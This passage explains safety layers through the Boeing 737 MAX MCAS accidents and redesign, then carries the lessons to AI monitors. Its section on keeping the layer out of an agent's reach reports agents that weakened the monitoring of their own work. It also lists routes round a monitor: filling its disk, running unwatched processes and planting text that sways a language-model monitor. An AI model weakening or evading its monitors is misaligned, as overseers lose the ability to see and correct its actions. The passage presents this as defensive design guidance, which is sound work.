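The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), in a few unusual conditions, such as an approach to a stall, this makes the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing corrected the feel with software called MCAS. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air) rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. Boeing designed MCAS to correct the aircraft's handling rather than as a safety layer, but it had a monitor and a threshold, and it could act without the pilots' approval.

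The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but a single false reading was enough to activate MCAS. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation agency, describes what the flight recorder showed:

1. The crew retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to act. It moved the stabiliser nose-down for 10 seconds.
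2. The pilots moved the stabiliser back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
3. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again, because the false reading was still above the threshold.
4. The pilots corrected this as well, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes.
5. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every command, but the last few only partly.

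MCAS started each command from wherever the stabiliser was, so any shortfall in the pilots' corrections added up. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by 2 each time, it is half a degree out after the first cycle and 2.5 degrees out after the fifth. Near the end of the Lion Air flight, the crew could no longer hold their altitude, and the recorder measured a force of 103 pounds (47 kg) on the control column, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation. The certification rules allow up to 75 pounds for a short time with both hands.

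MCAS was soft protection because the pilots could overrule it at any time with the trim switches, but each time they did, they also reset it.

The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but left it out of position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows two brief electric trim commands about half a minute before the crash, suggesting that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

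### Why the safety assessment missed the danger

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. It reassessed the hazard of an unwanted activation but kept the rating at "major", two classes below "catastrophic". That rating did not require Boeing to trace the effects of each component's failure, and KNKT says such an analysis could have identified MCAS's dependence on one sensor. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of whether Boeing tried the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. It first says Boeing evaluated it at low speed and rated it "minor", and later says the tests never went beyond 0.6 degrees.

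The simulator tests also left out the false sensor reading that caused the failure. Boeing only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The airline crews therefore had to deal with several problems at once, rather than the single one the test pilots faced.

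Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, react within three seconds and trim away the extra force. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. KNKT reports that the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, with an extra pilot in the cockpit who warned them that the aircraft was diving. After the crash, the FAA concluded from this earlier flight that an average crew could diagnose the failure and handle it with existing procedures, although one of the two crews that had faced the fault had died.

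The certification process made the fault easier to miss. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, explains that certification of a modified aircraft covers the changes and whatever they affect. Boeing had not changed the sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the process did not direct attention to how the sensors could affect MCAS. The panel recommended also examining the parts that affect a change. During certification, the draft operating manual for pilots also stopped mentioning MCAS, so the FAA board that decides on training was not fully aware of it.

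### The redesign

The redesign had to meet a stricter requirement: after a foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safety must not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. The FAA describes these changes:

| Problem | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading | One sensor could activate it | It compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they stay more than 5.5 degrees apart |
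| Repetition | Using the trim switches reset it | It acts once, then not again until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
| Accumulated movement | Every command added to the last | It stops at a limit that lets the pilots hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
| Faulty flight computer | The pilots had to react in time | A second computer checks the stabiliser commands and can block wrong ones |

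The 5.5-degree threshold allows for manufacturing tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. It is far below the disagreements of 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight.

When the sensors roughly agree, MCAS uses the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and the value it used last time. If it last used 4 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 9, it uses 4 again. A reading that jumps up and down on one side therefore has little effect.

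If the aircraft detects that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS keeps using the other sensor, with no second reading to check it against. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because even if the remaining sensor failed too, MCAS could still act only once, by at most 2.5 degrees.

### When the authority rule adapts to the fault

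Fixed rules determined how much MCAS could do. Many shared-control systems instead adjust the automation's authority to the situation, and a fault can corrupt the information they use to make that adjustment.

A braking assistant might be allowed to brake up to 1 m/s² harder than the car's average braking over the previous second, with the limit recalculated every second. If a fault makes it always brake at the limit, it brakes at 1 m/s² in the first second, which raises the limit to 2 m/s² for the next, and so on. On an empty road, a car travelling at 20 m/s would lose 15 m/s in five seconds and stop during the sixth. The assistant stays within the limit throughout because its own braking keeps raising that limit.

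Basing the limit on the driver's braking instead would help, but a driver who feels the car slowing may assume there is a hazard and brake too, which would raise the limit again.

Uzun and Yildiz address this problem for an aircraft in which the automation adds its own command to the pilot's. Their layer regulates the automation by the pilot's workload, which they define as

workload = (pilot's command)² + (rate of change of the command)².

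The layer keeps this number between an upper and a lower limit. In the earlier design, the limits depended on the aircraft's actual state, so when faulty automation pushed the aircraft off course, the limits moved with it and still allowed the faulty commands.

The remedy is to run a simulation alongside the real flight. The simulation starts from the aircraft's state when the automation switches on, and its simulated pilot flies the same task without assistance. The workload limits depend on the simulation, which the automation cannot influence. Another constraint keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one. Within these constraints, the layer chooses the assistance closest to what the automation proposes.

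In the worst case, the layer gives no assistance and the pilot flies alone. This safe fallback is always permitted because zero assistance always satisfies the constraints. It is the reverse of Auto GCAS, which takes control from the pilot, and it would not help an unconscious pilot.

Uzun and Yildiz tested the method in a simulation of an F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. They compared fault-free assistance with four faulty versions. The table shows the tracking error relative to that of a pilot flying alone.

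| Assistance | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 30.2% lower | 12.9% lower |
| Drifts steadily | 13.8% higher | 0.9% higher |
| Freezes at one value | 7.5% higher | 0.5% lower |
| Pushes the wrong way | 61.9% higher | 11.1% higher |
| Responds 35 times too strongly | 76.7% higher | 13.3% lower |

In the last case, the layer stabilized an unstable aircraft and made it track better than it did with the pilot alone. But when the assistance was healthy, the layer removed more than half of its benefit and changed its commands 57.7% of the time. Uzun and Yildiz see some value in this, because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.

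The test had no human pilot; it simulated the "real" pilot with the same equations as the reference pilot and gave both the same target angle. A human pilot who is tired, or who decides to fly somewhere else, will differ from the reference. The layer could then restrict the automation even though it is working correctly. Before anyone relies on the method, it needs a test with people whose behaviour the model predicts badly.

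### Sensors that do not fail together

A second sensor protects only against faults it does not share with the first. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If 5% of the failures have a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a bad calibration procedure, both fail on about one flight in 20,000, 50 times as often. Removing the shared cause would then do more good than making each sensor more reliable.

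Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. Detecting the disagreement was enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it. A layer that has to keep working needs a third source, preferably of a different kind, such as radar alongside two cameras.

The same reasoning applies to AI monitors. Two classifiers built from the same model can share the same faults, like two sensors from a badly calibrated batch. A monitor that reads only an agent's own summary of its work has no independent evidence of what the agent did.

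*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes several levels of protection for a proposed flight test. A neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another, and a safety layer would adjust its commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A separate system would confine the experiment to part of the aircraft's normal flight range and switch off both the network and its safety layer if the aircraft left that range. A human safety pilot could take over at any time. The safety layer could therefore fail without disabling the other protections.

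### Limits on size and repetition

Limiting each intervention does not limit their combined effect. MCAS limited each command to 2.5 degrees but not the number of commands. The designer should also limit the combined effect, measured from the state before the first intervention, as the redesigned MCAS does.

Limiting the size of an override can conflict with the layer's purpose. The example car needs full braking at the edge of the safe set, so a layer limited to half braking would brake more gently when wrong but could not guarantee a stop. Repeated overrides are easier to limit. If the driver cancels the braking for a suspected obstacle, the layer could require new evidence, such as detection by a second sensor, before braking for it again. If drivers cancel the braking several times on one trip, the layer could give only warnings until a mechanic has checked it.

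Designers have to run tests with ordinary operators to find out how large a false intervention those operators can handle. The redesigned MCAS has to leave pilots enough control with the column alone to fly the aircraft without first diagnosing the fault.

### What happens when the layer fails

A failed layer can let every proposal through, or it can put the fallback in control permanently. The right choice depends on which option stays safe for longer. MCAS switches off, because a pilot can fly a 737 without it. An emergency brake should also switch off and tell the driver, since braking hard on a motorway whenever its computer fails would cause accidents. An AI agent with access to a company's servers is usually safer stopped, so if its monitor stops responding, the system should hold any action that needs approval.

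Switching off the safety layer does not undo what it has already done, as the Ethiopian crew found. The designer has to decide who will restore the earlier state and consider whether they will have the strength and time to do it. After a normal activation, the redesigned MCAS moves the stabiliser back itself.

Operators also need to know when the protection is lost. The original Boeing 737 MAX had a message to warn pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The redesign made the message standard.

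A layer that seldom acts can be broken for months before anyone notices. At every power-up and after every landing, the redesigned flight computers therefore test the switches that block wrong stabiliser commands. Operators could test an AI monitor in a similar way, by sending a known harmful example through it at intervals to confirm that it still raises the alarm.

### Keeping the layer out of the agent's reach

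An AI agent that runs commands may be able to edit the program that supervises it, whereas a pilot cannot rewrite the flight computer's software during a flight. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

The layer should run under a separate account, and the agent should have no permission to change the layer's code, settings or logs. An agent might also get around the layer indirectly. It might fill the disk that the monitor writes to, start a second process that the monitor does not watch, or put text in a file that leads a language-model monitor to approve the next step. A designer can test for such routes in a copy of the system where the agent can do no damage, by giving it tasks that would be easier with the layer off.

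This restriction need not apply to the people in charge. They can keep the right to overrule the layer, as long as the agent cannot use their credentials and a broad instruction such as "fix whatever is blocking the build" does not count as permission.

### What the standards require

ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for run time assurance, requires developers to assure the monitor, the switching logic and the fallbacks to a level appropriate to the hazard. The supervised function can have a lower level of assurance. A hazard rating that is too low weakens every requirement that follows from it, as happened with MCAS.

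IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels. A protection system that acts only on demand must fail dangerously on fewer than one in 10 demands at level 1, and fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4. These limits apply to random hardware failures. For design errors, including software faults, the standard specifies how to develop and check the system. It also requires designers to analyse causes that could disable several channels at once.

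Guidance on AI is newer and less strict. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers road vehicles, calls for developers to argue from evidence that the remaining risk from AI errors is acceptable, and to keep monitoring it once the vehicles are in use. None of these documents gives a method for proving that a language-model monitor will recognise a harmful answer.

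### Testing the layer with its parts broken

The hazard analysis that Hobbs and colleagues used looks for four ways in which a command can be unsafe. It also covers cases where every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. For the example car, the four ways might be:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The car brakes fully for a shadow, with a lorry close behind |
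| Not given when needed | Mud covers the camera and the car does not brake |
| Given too early or too late | The designer forgot the half-second delay, so the brakes take effect only 15 m from the obstacle |
| Lasts too long or too short a time | The layer releases the brakes at 12 m/s with the obstacle still ahead |

The analyst then works backwards from each command to its possible causes, and a tester creates those causes. The tester can start with readings that drift, freeze, reverse or jump, then move on to late and missing data. The tester should introduce each fault at the sensor, so that every alarm and display that depends on the sensor also reacts. Boeing's simulator tests introduced the fault at the stabiliser and missed the effects on alarms and displays. Some operators should not know which fault is coming.

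Engineers can find unneeded interventions by running the layer without giving it control. Hobbs and colleagues mention an earlier flight test that did this with an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions. The system recorded when it would have taken over, while a safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. This method can reveal false alarms at little risk, but not how the operator would have reacted to an intervention.

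### How many successful trials are enough

If a layer fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 14 trials, this gives 19%, so even if the 14 successful F-16 test points had been independent, the layer could still fail almost one time in five. A single success, like the Lion Air flight before the crash, rules out only failure rates above 95%.

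| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If no failures occur, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too optimistic.

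The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use and do not repeat one another. Driving at the same cardboard car 3,000 times in the same light provides little evidence of how the layer will handle pedestrians in the rain. Engineers must also restart the count after changing the layer's software, unless they can show that the change does not affect the result. Running 3,000 trials on a language-model monitor is easy, but the bound does not apply when people search for the few inputs that defeat the monitor.

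Testing alone cannot show that a safety layer meets civil aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours, because that would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers have to combine proofs about the layer with tests of the assumptions behind those proofs, such as how hard a car can brake on a wet road.

### Measures to report together

A layer can look excellent on one measure by doing badly on another. A test report should therefore give at least these five:

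| Measure | How to calculate it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Number and severity of accidents or harmful outputs per hour or per task | The layer misses dangers or causes them |
| Unneeded interventions | Overrides per hour where a replay without the layer ends safely | The layer brakes for shadows |
| Size of change | Average and largest difference between the proposed output and the one that took effect | The layer seldom acts, but violently |
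| Task success | Share of all tasks that the system completes safely | The layer prevents harm only by stopping, like the guard that ended every risky drive |
| Time to return control | Time from the end of the danger until the operator has full control, including the longest case | The layer holds on too long |

The example car shows why one figure is not enough to evaluate a safety layer. Unlike last-resort switching, the layer with γ = 0.5 avoids the wet-road crash, but it also overrides a careful driver whom last-resort switching leaves alone. It would therefore score better than last-resort switching on a test that measured only harm, and worse on one that counted only unneeded interventions.

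Testers should report these measures separately for a healthy layer, for each fault they introduced, and for the system with the layer off. An average over all three can hide a rare fault that kills people. Along with the time to return control, testers should report how often the layer takes control again, since MCAS gave control back more than 20 times.
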